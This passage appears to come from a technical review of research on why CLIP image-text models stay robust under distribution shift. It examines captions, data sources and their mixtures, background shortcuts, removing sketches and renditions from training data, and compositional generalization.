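Fang and colleagues considered five explanations for CLIP's robustness: the size of its training set, the kind of images in it, the captions, the sentences used for zero-shot classification, and the contrastive objective. They excluded architecture and model size because Radford and colleagues had already found that neither affected the robustness of the CLIP models.

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both labels and natural text. Many ImageNet pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and an older ImageNet release listed their web addresses. The researchers used the addresses to build ImageNet-Captions, which pairs 463,622 training images with their original titles, descriptions and tags. The correct category appeared in the text for 94% of the images.

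A ResNet-50 version of CLIP trained on the captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet, while an ordinary classifier with the same image network trained on the labels scored 48.7%. On most of the shifts, both kinds of model fell on the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy under the shift, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the caption model from OpenAI's trained text network raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

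This is good evidence against the idea that captions made CLIP robust, though the low accuracies make the test less sensitive. The best caption model scored only 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, and the accuracy lines of different training sets converge near chance, so a difference would be hard to detect.

A second experiment used YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million captioned Flickr images. CLIP models trained on this set are robust, in that they are above the ImageNet line. Fang and colleagues took a network that had been trained on the images without their captions, using SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to match two altered versions of the same picture. They then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet categories, kept the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one, and used that category as an ordinary label in a second stage of training.

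The resulting classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under distribution shift. CLIP, trained on all the YFCC-15M images and captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Their effective robustness was similar, so a model can gain CLIP's robustness without learning to process language. The classifier's labels still came from captions, which made it possible to use millions of images that nobody had labelled by hand.

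The wording of the zero-shot sentences affected CLIP's accuracy but not its robustness. In more than a hundred tests, Fang and colleagues varied the templates, the category names and the number of synonyms, and even surrounded the names with random words. Some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by making the model much less accurate. Mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses has the same effect, because random guessing loses no accuracy under a distribution shift.

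Contrastive training did not explain the gains either. Three contrastive methods trained on ImageNet gave little or no effective robustness. One of them was a later version of SimCLR, the method that had given more robustness when trained on YFCC images.

Fang and colleagues ruled out training-set size by citing an earlier finding that training on random subsets moves a model along its accuracy line but not above it. The only remaining candidate was the training images, so they concluded that CLIP's robustness came from the greater diversity of those images.

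The experiments support the first half of that conclusion much better than the second. Fang and colleagues showed that replacing ImageNet's images with YFCC's changes robustness, but they never measured how diverse either set was. All of YFCC and a large part of ImageNet come from Flickr, so the number of websites cannot explain the difference. The two sets could differ in styles, backgrounds, subjects or how carefully people chose the pictures. YFCC might also contain more pictures like those in the tests. Its images are unevenly spread across ImageNet's categories, with 280,351 matched to the most common category and one to the rarest.

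*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) ran a more direct test, varying the number of training domains while keeping the base dataset, ImageNet-Captions, fixed. It found that adding domains helped substantially, but the models still did worse than one that had seen samples similar to the test data.

### Six sources and their mixtures

If variety in general made CLIP robust, combining images from several parts of the web should improve robustness. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Quality Not Quantity* with six sources of captioned images. They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image network on each source and measured effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

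| Source | Origin | Pairs, in millions | Where it stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 14.8 | Nowhere |
| LAION | Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages | 15.5 | ImageNet-R |
| Conceptual Captions | Unspecified web pages | 9.6 | ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps | Reddit | 11.9 | ObjectNet |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 5.0 | Nowhere |
| Shutterstock | Stock images | 15.5 | ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R |

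No source was best on every shift, and on ImageNetV2 all six fell on the same line. The differences seem to depend on how well each source covered the kind of images in the test. The random Shutterstock samples that Nguyen and colleagues published include a hand-drawn plant and other illustrations, and such images probably explain Shutterstock's lead on sketches. RedCaps consists mostly of photographs that Reddit users posted, and ObjectNet tests recognition of photographed objects. But Nguyen and colleagues did not count how many training images resembled those in each test, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

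Nguyen and colleagues then mixed YFCC and LAION, taking 7.5 million pairs from each to keep the total at 15 million. The mixture's accuracy line lay between those of its two sources. Using all 30 million pairs did not change this, and varying the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's position to the other's. A mixture of all six sources, with 2.7 million pairs from each, was less robust on each shift than the best single source for that shift. They describe this as diluting the best source's robustness and advise against creating a "diverse" dataset by sampling at random from everything available.

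In another experiment, they averaged the outputs of two CLIP models, one trained only on YFCC and the other only on LAION. The averaged model fell on the same line as a single model trained on an equal mixture of both. Neither of the two original models had seen the other's data, so neither could have learned from the differences between the sources. If the model trained on the mixture had used those differences to discard shortcuts, as invariant risk minimization tries to do, it should have done better than the averaged model.

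The result counts less against diverse training data if a developer does not know which shift to expect. The two-source mixtures were less robust than the better of their sources but more robust than the worse one. Shutterstock is a good choice for a developer who expects sketches, but a mixture reduces the risk of choosing the wrong source. This benefit comes from broad coverage and doesn't require the model to learn a more general rule.

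### Why mixing gives an intermediate result

Nguyen and colleagues explain the dilution with a simple mathematical model. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and a list of measurements x equal to yθ plus random noise. The vector θ is the direction in which the two classes differ, and each data source has its own θ. A linear classifier trained on a source learns to approximate that source's θ.

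Suppose that test 1 has direction θ₁ and test 2 has direction θ₂. With many measurements per example, the accuracy on test i is

acc_i = Φ(k · s_i · cos(θ_i, θ)).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a score into a probability, and s_i is the strength of the signal in test i relative to its noise. The cosine measures how closely the training direction matches the test direction. The number k combines the amount of training data, their noisiness and the randomness of the training algorithm. Undoing Φ and dividing one test by the other gives

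Φ⁻¹(acc₂) / Φ⁻¹(acc₁) = s₂ cos(θ₂, θ) / (s₁ cos(θ₁, θ)).

Because the factor k cancels, more data or a better algorithm raises both accuracies but keeps the model on the same line. Only a change in the training direction can alter the slope. This matches what Taori, Miller and their colleagues found when they trained on subsets.

The training direction for a mixture of two sources is the weighted average of their individual directions. The mixture's slope is a fraction, and after a common factor cancels, its numerator and denominator are also weighted averages of the two sources' values, with the same weights. The mixture's slope must therefore lie between the slopes of the two sources.

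For example, suppose photographs and sketches are equally noisy tests whose directions are 60 degrees apart. Source A points towards photographs, which gives a slope of cos 60°/cos 0° = 0.5. Source B points halfway between the two tests, which gives a slope of 1. If each model scores 84% on photographs, the model trained on A scores 69% on sketches and the model trained on B scores 84%. An equal mixture of A and B points 15 degrees away from photographs, and the model trained on it scores 77% on sketches.

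The mathematical model reproduces the experiment well, but its assumptions largely determine the result. Each source has a single direction, and training on two sources can only average their directions. Such a learner cannot detect that one cue is stable across sources while another changes. Robustness in the model depends entirely on coverage, meaning how closely the training data resemble each test, so the model cannot show whether a deep network could learn more from varied sources.

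The same framework also suggests why filtering can work. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if a fairly robust model scores the examples in a noisy dataset, and higher-scoring examples are more likely to be kept, then training on the kept examples gives a slope closer to that of the robust model. LAION's makers did something similar when they removed pairs to which a CLIP model gave a similarity below 0.3. The resulting dataset has less variety, at least in that whole pairs are discarded, but it can produce a more robust model.

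Nguyen and colleagues used 5 to 15 million pairs per source, far fewer than OpenAI did. They argue that their findings should extend to larger sets because models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer had shown the same effective robustness trend as OpenAI's CLIP.

### How much robustness remains to explain

How much robustness there is to explain also depends on the baseline. Shi and colleagues proposed correcting the baseline by using two in-distribution tests instead of one, which makes it a plane instead of a line. On the log-odds scale, it predicts a model's out-of-distribution accuracy as a weighted sum of its accuracies on ImageNet and on a test drawn from LAION, plus a constant.

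When ImageNet was the only in-distribution test, average effective robustness was 2.59 points for models trained on YFCC and 5.96 for those trained on LAION. Adding a second in-distribution test reduced these averages to 0.77 and 0.00. The fit improved most on ImageNet-R, which consists of art and other renditions. Across 107 models trained on ImageNet, LAION or both, ImageNet accuracy alone explained about 22% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy, and the two tests together explained 98%.

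Shi and colleagues also tried the method on CLIP models they had not used to fit the plane, which others had trained on LAION. The models' average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, though about 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

These figures mean that CLIP performs about as well on sketches as one would expect from its accuracy on ImageNet and ordinary web images together. Those web images include drawings and paintings, as experiments that remove those styles show. A CLIP model can still recognize far more sketches than an ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy. This advantage comes from the training data, as Fang and colleagues concluded, but much of it may be knowledge of more kinds of image.

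The correction needs a test drawn from each model's training data, so researchers cannot apply it properly to OpenAI's original CLIP, whose dataset OpenAI has not released. The correction also assumes that the two in-distribution sources are closer to each other than to the shifted tests, which is doubtful if one source contains many drawings and the shifted test consists of sketches.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

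Most of the ImageNet variants change many things at once or change the visual style. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin et al., 2024) looked for shortcuts that CLIP might have learned from the web. Its CounterAnimals benchmark uses photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife.

For each type of animal they collected 300 to 800 recent photographs, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran a CLIP model and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in the easy group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in the hard group. This left 45 types of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The CLIP model recognized 98% of polar bears on snow and 71% on grass.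 For vultures, its accuracy was 88% against the sky and 42% in trees.

Wang and colleagues tested many combinations of architecture and training data. The table gives their results for one architecture, ViT-B/16, which divides each picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. The first five models are versions of CLIP, and the last is an ordinary classifier.

| Training data | Easy group | Hard group | Drop, in points |
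|---|---|---|---|
| LAION, 400 million pairs | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| LAION, 2 billion pairs | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| DataComp, 1 billion filtered pairs | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 |
| DFN, 2 billion filtered pairs | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| ImageNet with labels | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |

Five times as much LAION data made almost no difference, which fits the view that more pictures from the same kind of source bring the same correlations. Models trained on filtered data had smaller drops, and so did larger models. Among models trained on the 2 billion LAION pairs, the drop shrank from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for the largest network.

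A smaller drop can reflect higher overall accuracy. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for effective robustness, but their accuracies leave some doubt about how much filtering contributed. On the log-odds scale, a line through the smallest and largest of those LAION models predicts 64.3% on the hard group for the DataComp ViT-B/16, which scored 64.2%. For a larger DataComp model, the line predicts 80.2%, and the model scored 79.9%. The two corresponding DFN models fall about two points below the line. By this rough calculation, filtering made the models more accurate but did not increase their effective robustness.

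The ImageNet classifiers scored between zero and about three points above this CLIP line. Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP models do not always generalize better than ImageNet models. But they had chosen the photographs using a CLIP model's accuracy, and other CLIP models are likely to share its weaknesses. ImageNet-A has the opposite bias, since its makers chose pictures that an ImageNet classifier got wrong. Which kind of model ranks higher can therefore depend on which model's mistakes were used to choose the test images.

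*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) also found evidence that CLIP uses backgrounds. It tested OpenAI's CLIP on a dataset that places the same birds against land and water. CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. Nobody had selected these pictures for CLIP's errors, and CLIP still used the background as a shortcut after training on 400 million varied image-text pairs.

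Wang and colleagues also tested whether the contrastive objective offers any protection. They proved that a simplified linear version of CLIP will make many errors on misleading backgrounds if, in training, a background nearly always accompanies an object and gives a strong enough signal. They then fine-tuned real CLIP models on pictures of nine kinds of object, with each kind appearing on one particular background colour about 80% of the time. When the colours changed, the contrastive objective gave no meaningful advantage over ordinary training, even if the captions had named the background colour. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' conclusion that CLIP's robustness did not come from the objective.

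### Later CLIP-type models

Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 models on their edited pictures, including versions of SigLIP 2, a more recent image-text model. The best model, a large network trained on 5 billion filtered image-text pairs, recognized 65.2% of objects placed against new backgrounds. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 recognized 52.2%. The newer models do better, but they still make many errors on these pictures.

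Four of the models share an architecture, ViT-L/14, but were trained on different data. Their accuracy on the pictures with new backgrounds ranged from 56.5% with OpenAI's data to 62.2% with DataComp. The share of errors that Agarwal and colleagues attributed to the background varied little, from 15.7% to 17.1%. They conclude that carefully selected data reduce reliance on backgrounds, but this effect is small when the architecture is held fixed. The share was higher for some SigLIP 2 models than for the older models, at 20% to 36%, even though most of those SigLIP 2 models were more accurate.

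The size of the object mattered more. When Agarwal and colleagues made the objects smaller, the best model's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 39.3%, and the share of background-driven errors nearly doubled to 30.4%. Some of this increase may be reasonable, because the background is useful evidence when an object is hard to see, as with the animal blurred by fog.

When *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* isolated the object in CounterAnimals images, the gap barely changed for some models. Two of them were trained on filtered data, a large DataComp model with a gap of around 10 points and a large DFN model with a gap of around 6. Better training data might therefore improve the scores without changing how much a model relies on scenery.

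Other comparisons suggest that the answer depends on the kind of failure. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP models resist spurious correlations better than linear classifiers do, but do significantly worse with ambiguous category names and with writing in pictures. Larger CLIP models did better on its tests.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four CLIP models with the same architecture but different training sets. Attacks using ImageNet-R, a dataset of art and other renditions of objects, succeeded 6.3% to 9.5% of the time across the four models, the narrowest range of any attack tested. All four models were trained on large web collections, so each may already have seen plenty of art. Because the study was about attacks on models, it is weaker evidence about natural shifts.

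### Causes that finished models cannot separate

Public CLIP models usually differ in more than one respect. The DataComp and LAION datasets differ in both size and filtering, and the filtering may have changed the mix of styles, the accuracy of the captions and the number of images that resemble the tests. When a model trained on DataComp does better, any of these differences could be the reason. Outsiders can't inspect the training data for OpenAI's model, so they can't count the sketches or the cows on beaches in it.

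Diversity and coverage are especially hard to separate by comparing finished models, because they usually increase together, and either could then explain why a model improved. The researcher has the same problem as the network that had to tell stars from moons when shape and position always went together. Adding more models in which diversity and coverage increase together does not help, just as more pictures of stars in the same two corners would not have helped the network.

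Retraining a model with one kind of image removed, or with the same number of images but different variety, would help show what made CLIP robust. At CLIP's scale, this takes a lot of computing power. Radford and colleagues' largest ResNet version took 18 days to train on 592 graphics processors, so researchers who want to vary one property at a time usually have to use smaller models and much smaller training sets.

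## Removing whole visual styles from the training data

CLIP might recognize a sketch of a cow because its varied training taught it what cows look like in any style, or because it had already seen many sketches of cows. Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness to its training images, which fits both explanations. LAION's image-text pairs, unlike OpenAI's, are public, so researchers can delete some of them, train a new CLIP model on the rest and test which abilities it lacks.

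### Deleting the closest matches

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) began by measuring how closely LAION's images resemble those in the ImageNet test sets. It compared images using the features of a trained CLIP model, which are similar for pictures that share content and style. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had a near-duplicate in LAION, while 0.04% had one in ImageNet's training set. A model trained on LAION correctly classified about 35% of the test sketches with no close counterpart in LAION, and up to 69% of those with a near-copy there.

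These figures fit the coverage explanation, but sketches with many near-copies on the web may also be easy to recognize because they are typical. The researchers therefore took about 200 million deduplicated LAION pairs, removed 50, 100 or 150 million of them, and retrained. Removing the images most similar to a test reduced accuracy on that test much more than removing images at random. Removing the 100 million least similar images, about half of this varied dataset, did not measurably reduce accuracy.

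Deleting 50 million images removes far more than close matches, so the main experiment used ImageNet to set the cutoff. For each test sketch, the researchers found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that picture. For example, if the closest ImageNet picture to a sketch of a cow had a similarity of 0.6, they deleted every LAION image whose similarity to that sketch was above 0.6. They also added ImageNet's training pictures to LAION, with simple captions. The resulting dataset resembled the test sketches no more closely than ImageNet does, but it kept about 96% of LAION's images.

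Deleting these 8.3 million images lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. For ImageNet-R, the same procedure removed 5.7 million images and lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. The other four tests had fewer than 400,000 close matches each, and deleting them barely changed the results.

The pruned model scored 30 points higher on the sketches than the roughly 14% that the usual accuracy line predicts for an ImageNet classifier with the same 68% accuracy on ImageNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches were not the main reason for CLIP's performance and credited the scale and diversity of its data.

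They also pointed out that the procedure deletes a sketch of a dog that looks like a test sketch of a dog, but leaves sketches of other animals and objects in the training set. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the idea that the model handles test sketches well because it trained on close look-alikes, but not against the idea that it does so because it trained on sketches in general. The researchers had considered deleting every sketch, but decided against it because they would have needed a nearly perfect sketch detector and it was unclear whether a tattoo, or a small drawing on an object in a photograph, should count.

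### Training on photographs alone

Most of the same group then built such a detector. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "domain contamination" for training data that contain the style of a supposedly unfamiliar test, even if no training image duplicates a test image. The researchers sorted images into photographs and renditions, which include sketches, paintings and graphics.

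One annotator labelled 19,000 random LAION images as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, mainly by texture. An image with fine-grained texture counted as a photograph, even with a logo or an artificial background, and an image with flat or simplified texture counted as a rendition. An image of a tattoo on a clearly visible hand counted as ambiguous. Two more annotators relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority vote agreed with the original label 93% of the time.

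The researchers trained several classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and chose one to find photographs and another to find renditions. They set each classifier's threshold so that it was right about 98% of the images it accepted in a validation set. These strict thresholds also excluded many good images, and the photograph classifier accepted only 41% of the real photographs. The two classifiers extracted 57 million photographs, called LAION-Natural, and 16 million renditions, called LAION-Rendition, from the 200 million LAION images, leaving out nearly two thirds of them.

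The researchers also ran the classifiers on a training set from the 2023 study that had been pruned of close matches to all six tests. At least 6.4% of its images, or about 12 million, were still renditions. Before that pruning, at least 7.9% of LAION's images were renditions, so the pruning had left most of them in place. The small drop in accuracy in 2023 was therefore weak evidence that CLIP doesn't need renditions in its training data.

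Conversely, the test sets of renditions contained some photographs. Several of these sets came from DomainNet, a collection that shows 345 kinds of object as photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick line drawings. In a sample of 1,000 DomainNet "paintings", the annotator found 101 photographs. Removing such images from the tests lowered the photograph-trained model's average on renditions from 22.0% to 17.8%.

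The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests. Each model trained on about 57 million images, so the amount of data cannot explain the differences.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

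Replacing less than a quarter of the photographs with renditions, such as sketches, more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a point. Adding more photographs did not close the gap on renditions. At every size from 4 million to 57 million images, the model trained on photographs was only about 0.4 times as accurate on most rendition tests as a model trained on the same number of random LAION images. The photograph-trained model's effective robustness matched that of other LAION models on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which consist mostly of photographs, but was much lower on sketches and other renditions.

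Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training creates only an "illusion" of generalization to new domains. That seems too strong given their results. A model trained almost entirely on photographs scored 17.8% on the rendition tests, where random guessing would score at most 0.5% because each test has at least 200 categories.

The 17.8% figure could be too high or too low. A classifier with 98% precision lets some non-photographs through, and any renditions among them would have helped the model. But the strict threshold probably selected the most typical photographs, and a more varied collection might transfer better to drawings. The researchers also did not match the objects shown in the two datasets, so LAION-Natural may contain fewer pictures of some tested objects. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because the model trained on LAION-Natural had the highest accuracy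 on photographs.

An estimated 8% to 14% of the random LAION images were renditions, compared with 23% of the mixture with 13 million renditions, but models trained on the two sets scored almost the same on renditions. Ambiguous images that combine both styles, such as a photograph with a large drawn element, may have made up for the smaller share of renditions in the random set. The researchers expect such images to be especially useful but did not test them.

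### Photographs make renditions easier to learn

In another experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues started with training sets containing different numbers of photographs and added more and more renditions to each. Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions, so they must learn something from photographs that also helps with renditions. It might be the shapes of particular objects or something more general, such as how to detect outlines.

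A small number of renditions still improved accuracy on renditions more than a much larger number of extra photographs did. Adding renditions also slightly improved accuracy on photographs, although this benefit soon levelled off.

The best ratio of photographs to renditions is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. The text recommends one to three photographs per rendition, but a figure caption recommends one to three renditions per photograph. Only a one-to-one ratio fits both recommendations.

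Training only on photographs removes all the test styles (sketches, paintings and clip art) from the data, along with nearly all variety in style. Either loss could explain the poor results. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to leave out one style and keep the others.

### Leaving out one style at a time

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) did this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*. They trained CLIP models on ImageNet-Captions, which consists almost entirely of photographs, and added images from DomainNet. They tested the models on 15 of DomainNet's categories, including lions, pizzas and tractors, and the models had to choose among all 345 category names. Every model had seen photographs of the 15 categories. When sketches were the test style, the four main training mixtures were:

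- photographs only
- photographs and the four other styles, but no sketches
- photographs, and sketches of the 330 categories outside the test
- photographs, the four other styles, and sketches of those 330 categories

The mixture without sketches tests domain generalization, because the whole style is new. The mixtures with some sketches test compositional generalization, which is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar elements. For example, the model has seen sketches of dogs and photographs of lions, and now has to recognize a sketch of a lion. The researchers kept the mixtures at about the same total size, except that the one with only photographs was slightly smaller. They also trained models on several further mixtures. The full results for sketches were:

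| Added to the photographs | Without other styles | With four other styles |
|---|---|---|
| No sketches | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| Sketches of the 330 other categories | 19.2% | 28.1% |
| Sketches of objects outside the 345 categories | 27.1% | 36.9% |
| Sketches of all 345 categories | 50.3% | 44.3% |

The rise from 19.5% to 30.1% is the clearest evidence here that variety helps with something new, since neither model had trained on DomainNet's sketches. ImageNet contains a few renditions, but these probably matter little. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on only ImageNet's photographs, accuracy on renditions did not change significantly.

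Some of the other styles helped more than others. Kempf and colleagues added them one at a time to the mixture with sketches of the 330 categories. Clip art and paintings raised accuracy strongly, while infographics and quick drawings did little or slightly reduced it. In a matching experiment with clip art as the test, sketches helped most. Clip art and sketches both tend to show objects with simplified texture, so some of the 10.6-point gain may come from training on a style already close to the test, rather than from the number of styles.

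Once the training data included sketches of the tested categories, adding other styles lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 44.3%. Because the total size was held constant, the other styles replaced photographs and sketches that were more useful for this test. Nguyen and colleagues had found a similar dilution when they mixed web sources. Variety of style helped only when the training data lacked sketches of the tested categories.

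Adding other styles also helped with two different image networks and a different contrastive objective. The benefit was smaller when the researchers started from a web dataset of roughly 10 million images. Accuracy on sketches then rose from 48.3% to 51.2%. That dataset already contained many sketches and clip-art images, and the added DomainNet images made up a smaller share of the total.

### Why sketches of some categories can hurt

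Adding sketches of 330 categories to photographs in the training data did not improve accuracy on sketches of 15 other categories, and it slightly lowered accuracy when the training set also included other styles. Kempf and colleagues suspected a shortcut. Every DomainNet sketch in training came with one of 330 names, so the model could learn that a sketch always shows one of those things. All 330 names were also possible answers in the test. Given a sketch of a lion, the model might therefore answer "dog", because it had seen sketches of dogs but never of lions.

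To test this idea, the researchers replaced those sketches with ImageNet sketches of objects that were not among the 345 possible answers. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9% with the other styles and from 19.2% to 27.1% without them. Any association between sketches and the training names now did little harm, because those names were no longer possible answers. In another experiment, they kept the unrelated sketches and gradually removed categories that were possible answers, and accuracy rose at nearly every step. Ordinary classifiers improved in the same way, from 22.2% to 30.1%, so the problem does not depend on captions.

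The style of the drawing plays the same role here as the grass behind the cow. If a new style appears with only some of the objects, the model can use it as a shortcut, just as it could use a colour that appeared with only some shapes. An engineer can avoid this harmful overlap only by knowing the list of answers in advance, but Kempf and colleagues note that people often apply CLIP to tasks that nobody had in mind during training.

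### Why quick line drawings fail

DomainNet's quick drawings are simple, doodle-like line drawings. A model trained on photographs, the other styles and quick drawings of the 330 categories recognized 50.7% of new quick drawings from those categories, but only 1.7% of quick drawings from the 15 held-out categories. The model had learned to interpret quick drawings, but only of things it had already seen drawn that way.

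Kempf and colleagues first suspected that the captions were the problem. Half of the DomainNet captions named the style, as in "a doodle of a lion", which might have encouraged the model to represent doodles separately from other styles. They retrained the model with neutral captions such as "an image of a lion". The model's final features for quick drawings moved closer to those for other styles, but accuracy on the unseen categories was still only 0.7%.

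They then looked at the earlier stages of the computation. For each category in each style, they estimated how much setting each neuron's output to zero would change the model's score for that category. They kept the most influential tenth of the neurons in each layer and linked each one to the three earlier neurons that affected it most. This produced a circuit, which is a map of the main steps the model uses to recognize, for example, a painted dog.

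Quick drawings shared the fewest important neurons with other styles. Their circuits were also the least similar, with an average similarity of 0.218, compared with 0.268 for the other styles. The model seems to use partly separate circuits to recognize a photograph of a dog and a quick drawing of one, even though both circuits produce similar final features. It can learn to recognize quick drawings of a category if its training includes quick drawings of that category, but photographs of lions do little to help it recognize a quick drawing of a lion.

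Where variety did help, the model shared more features across styles. Kempf and colleagues compared the most important features for the same category in different styles. Adding the other styles to the training set increased the overlap by 7.1 percentage points for clip art and 4.1 for sketches. They used models based on the web dataset of roughly 10 million images, because the method extracted poor features from those based on ImageNet-Captions.

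According to the published abstract, successful generalization requires sufficiently shared representations and circuits. The evidence does not fully support this claim, because no one tested whether making the model share more of its computation improved accuracy. The lack of shared circuits might result from how little a doodle and a photograph have in common, rather than being a separate cause of the failure.

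*Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) also reports difficulty with quick drawings, using a different method. Its classifiers were trained on 20 photographs per DomainNet category plus generated images in the style of each test. Accuracy improved considerably on clip art, paintings and sketches but only a little on quick drawings, probably because the image generator could not imitate them closely enough. Since the prompts named the test style, these gains are better evidence that covering a style in training helps than that classifiers transfer to an unknown style.

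### How much variety can replace coverage

The results for all five styles allow a rough comparison of the two explanations. In the table below, the gap is the difference in accuracy between training on photographs alone and training on every style, including images of the tested categories in the test style. The last column shows the percentage of that gap closed by adding the other styles, without any DomainNet images in the test style. These percentages are calculated from the accuracies Kempf and colleagues report.

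| Test style | Photographs only | Other styles added | Test style and categories included | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 20.3% | 27.4% | 36.6% | 44% |
| Sketches | 19.5% | 30.1% | 44.3% | 43% |
| Infographics | 11.8% | 13.6% | 18.8% | 26% |
| Quick drawings | 0.8% | 4.8% | 51.5% | 8% |
| Paintings | 34.1% | 33.8% | 41.8% | None |

Variety closed somewhat less than half of the gap in the two best cases and none of it for paintings. It may not have helped with paintings because they often contain nearly as much detail as photographs, so training on flatter styles such as clip art added little. The model trained on photographs already did better on paintings than on any other style.

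Adding sketches of unrelated objects raised accuracy on sketches by a further 6.8 points, from 30.1% to 36.9%. This gain is hard to classify as transfer or coverage. The training data now included the style but not the combination of style and object, so the model still had to apply what it had learned about lions from other images. Transfer closed about 70% of the gap for sketches if this gain counts as transfer, and 43% if it counts as coverage. The split is approximate either way, because the unrelated sketches came from a different collection.

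Closing the rest of the gap required images of the tested categories in the test style, and a few were not enough. Kempf and colleagues added these images in stages, from 5% of those available to all of them. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number of images for most styles and reached its maximum only with the full set. If the model had needed only a few examples of, say, sketched lions, most of the improvement should have come from the first images added.

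This also helps reconcile the two studies of LAION. The 2023 training set no longer had the sketches most like the test images, but it still contained other sketches, paintings and clip art. Kempf and colleagues compare it to their own mixture of other styles and unrelated sketches, which came closest to full coverage. They suggest that compositional generalization kept accuracy high after the pruning, though they say other factors could have contributed. LAION-Natural contained almost no sketches, paintings or clip art, and models trained on it were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained on a random LAION sample.

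Other work on CLIP also finds that coverage matters a great deal and that some transfer occurs. Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-Training Concept Frequency Is Predictive of CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, found that accuracy on a concept rises linearly as its frequency in the training data grows exponentially. If ten times as many examples add five points of accuracy, adding another five takes a hundred times the original number. Covering rare concepts well therefore takes a great deal of data. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* tested combinations of objects that never appeared together in training, and found that CLIP's accuracy on them was also predictable from its training data. A model that can combine familiar objects would need fewer examples of each rare scene.

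*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* reports that further training on ImageNet lowered CLIP's accuracy on datasets that were far from ImageNet by the paper's measure. The paper describes this drop as consistent with domain contamination. One possible reason for the drop is that the original model had seen similar images on the web, and the further training overwrote part of what it had learned from them.

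Nobody has yet repeated the experiment of leaving out one style at the scale of LAION. Kempf and colleagues propose extending the photograph-and-rendition classifier to separate sketches, paintings and other styles, but they lacked the computing power to train on the resulting datasets. Their own base datasets ranged from about half a million to 10 million images, and they did not determine how the effect of adding styles depends on the size and variety of the base dataset.

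## Varying the amount and the variety of data separately

Web datasets usually become more varied as they grow, so comparing a small one with a large one cannot show whether the added size or the added variety helped. Suppose the maker of the cow recognizer can add 10,000 photographs, either all from the same dairy pastures or of cows in new surroundings. A fair comparison has to change either the number of images or their variety while keeping the other the same.

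### A grid of colours and shapes

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) made such comparisons with pictures whose contents they could control. They call a property such as colour or shape a concept, and each concept has n values, such as red and blue for colour. Two concepts form a grid of n × n combinations. Each value appears in training with only k values of the other concept, and the test uses the remaining combinations. With n = 4 and k = 2, training covers eight of the sixteen combinations.

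They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch to name both concepts in each picture. The pictures included coloured digits, abstract shapes, and rendered animals against different backgrounds. They picked the best version of each network by its accuracy on the test itself, so the results are somewhat optimistic.

The clearest comparison uses ten digits in ten colours and keeps the training set at 60,000 images. The network scored 66.0% on unseen combinations when each digit appeared in four colours, and 95.1% when each appeared in eight. Across the datasets, accuracy on unseen combinations passed 90% in most cases, but only when training included more than about 75% of the grid of combinations. On the abstract shapes, it was only 80.1% even when each shape had appeared in 13 of 14 colours.

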